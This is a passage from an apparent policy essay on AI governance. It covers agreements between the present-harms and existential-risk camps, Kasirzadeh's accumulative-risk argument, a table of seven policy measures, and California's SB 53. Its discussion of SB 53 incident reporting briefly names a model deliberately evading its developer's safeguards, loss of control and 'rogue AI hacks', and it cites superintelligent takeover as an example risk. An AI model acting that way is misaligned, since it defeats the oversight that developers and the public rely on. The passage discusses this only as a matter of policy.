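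Stix and Maas argue that a united community has more influence. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, by Stix and Maas's account, lost a chance to shape policy. Three or four cases make the claim plausible, but they are too few to show that unity caused these outcomes.

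Stix and Maas acknowledge that the approach has drawbacks. An agreement can be brittle because the groups haven't worked out its limits. Two groups might both want a company to delay publishing a model, then disagree about whether academics who study bias should get a copy. The agreement is also a stopgap, and settling on one policy early may cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to a better one.

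The third danger is vagueness. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreement on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", from agreement on particular practices. Abstract phrases are useful in a constitution because courts can spend decades working out what they mean. No court interprets a promise to develop AI "responsibly", so Stix and Maas want agreements on specific actions, such as certifying products that pass named safety tests.

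### When smaller harms add up

An incompletely theorized agreement does not settle the dispute about priorities. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further, arguing that present harms could become an existential risk.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses "decisive" for the usual picture, in which an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, ends humanity or ruins its prospects. On the "accumulative" picture, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irrecoverable collapse, much as greenhouse gas emissions that are each tiny can together change the climate irreversibly.

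Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI has spread disinformation, surveillance and insecure devices, and has put a large share of people out of work. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash. People who no longer trust any source of information cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

An example with invented numbers shows why this would change priorities. Suppose ten major shocks are coming, and each one has a 0.1% chance of making a healthy society collapse permanently and a 1% chance of doing so to a weakened society. Over all ten shocks, the risk is about 1% for the healthy society and 9.6% for the weakened one. Halving the number of shocks would reduce the weakened society's risk to 4.9%, so restoring its health would help much more. Nobody knows the real numbers, or how much AI's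 present harms make a society more likely to collapse after a shock.

If Kasirzadeh is right, researchers should study combinations of social harms as seriously as they study superintelligence. Regulators in many sectors would need to share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system, and governments would also need central oversight of the most advanced AI. Some spending on present harms would also count as spending on existential risk, which would weaken the distraction argument's assumption that the two compete.

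But this would not raise the priority of every present harm. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all of them have existential implications. Insecure power grids are clearly relevant to how a collapse could happen, while a single unfair loan refusal hardly is. That refusal is still unfair to the applicant, and people who work on discrimination may not want its priority to depend on how much it contributes to a collapse.

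Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. In reality, people notice harm, organise against it and change the rules. Examples from 2026 include voters' anger about data centres and the states' many chatbot laws. Such corrections can come too late, but anyone who predicts an accumulative collapse has to explain why the damage would outpace the repairs. Kasirzadeh points to Covid as proof that trouble now spreads worldwide, but Covid also showed that a highly connected world can absorb a severe shock.

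### Seven measures compared

Whichever picture is right, governments have to choose particular measures, and some serve both aims much better than others.

| Measure | Helps with present harms? | Helps with advanced AI? | Where the aims conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes, if it covers everyday harms | Yes, if small incidents precede large ones | Victims want reports published, but details can help attackers |
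| Independent audits | Yes | Yes, for dangers that auditors can test | The two kinds of audit need different experts and access |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Which employees and complaints the law covers |
| Liability | Yes | Partly | Whether the developer or the user of a system pays |
| Limits on computing power | Very little, apart from energy use | Yes, while advanced AI needs a lot of it | Researchers outside big companies want more computing power |
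| Licensing of frontier models | Only if the licence sets conditions about them | Yes | Licences can shut out small firms and open models |
| Bias rules for hiring or credit | Yes | Hardly | They apply to employers and banks, which are far more numerous than AI labs |

### What California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses several of these measures. The state enacted it on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*. It applies to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

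According to a California Legislature analysis, the law had three sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first campaigns mainly on economic inequality and corporate power, and the last on severe risks from AI. The law addresses both sets of concerns by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and setting up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing service meant to make AI research more equitable. This looks very much like an incompletely theorized agreement, and a fairly specific one.

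SB 53's incident reporting system mostly addresses concerns about advanced AI. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Members of the public can also file reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what counts, including a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone or does major damage to property, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. A job applicant rejected by a biased program has no incident to report under this law.

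Accumulative risks also fall outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes chatbot conversations in which every answer may be acceptable by itself, but repetition over months causes harm. A system that records only single incidents would miss this harm.

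AI safety laws can miss even incidents involving advanced AI. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident this year. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

A wider definition would cost money. Suppose an office can investigate 500 reports a year and receives 40 about frontier models. If it also received 5,000 complaints about biased software and handled all the reports and complaints in order of arrival, it would investigate only about four of the 40 frontier reports that year. Separate staff for each kind of report would avoid this, but the state would have to pay for both.

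The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), though officials may share them with the legislature and the federal government. Secrecy makes sense for an unfixed security flaw but is a poor fit for discrimination, because people often don't know that a program treated them differently until someone publishes the figures.

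Outside audits can help with both present harms and advanced AI, but an auditor trained for one is of little use for the other. An auditor of hiring software compares how often it selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 that American agencies use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. An auditor of a frontier model might spend weeks trying to make it help with a weapon, with access to secrets the developer wants to protect. SB 53 makes developers disclose the role of any outside evaluators but, unlike the Illinois law, doesn't require an audit.

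Whistleblower protection costs the state little and can help expose either kind of harm. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies. The law's new protections cover employees whose work involves critical safety risks, so they may not help an engineer on another team who sees something alarming.

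*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes liability as one of the things lawmakers gave up to get SB 53 passed. Liability works best for present harms, where a victim can sue and the company can pay. If a company worth $20 billion causes $100 billion of damage, it can pay for at most a fifth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the rest. After an existential catastrophe, there would be nobody to sue. SB 53 instead relies on civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that earns $500 million.

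California is already adding to SB 53. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). SB 53 has therefore been a useful stopgap, since agreeing on disclosure first did not prevent stricter proposals a year later.

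### Where the aims come apart

Limits on computing power do almost nothing about biased software, because such software needs so little of it. Even the 70-billion-parameter model in DeepMind's work on scaling laws took about 6 × 10^23 calculations to train, less than a hundredth of SB 53's threshold, and a program that ranks job applications may need far less. A strict limit could reduce AI's energy use, which critics of data centres would welcome. But it could also work against CalCompute, which exists to give more researchers access to computing power.

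Licensing creates a sharper conflict, over openness. Researchers who study bias often want developers to publish their models so that anyone can examine them. People worried about biological weapons see publication as the worst outcome because it can't be undone. A licence could address present harms, for example by requiring developers to disclose their training data, as Gebru and colleagues want. But the cost of complying would favour the largest companies.

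Bias rules for hiring and credit can protect people from a simple scoring formula as well as from a frontier model, but they don't stop anyone from building a dangerous system. At most, they give officials practice in examining software and getting records from companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience policies seem better suited to addressing both present harms and advanced AI, because a hospital that secures its computers is safer from today's criminals and from later AI systems.
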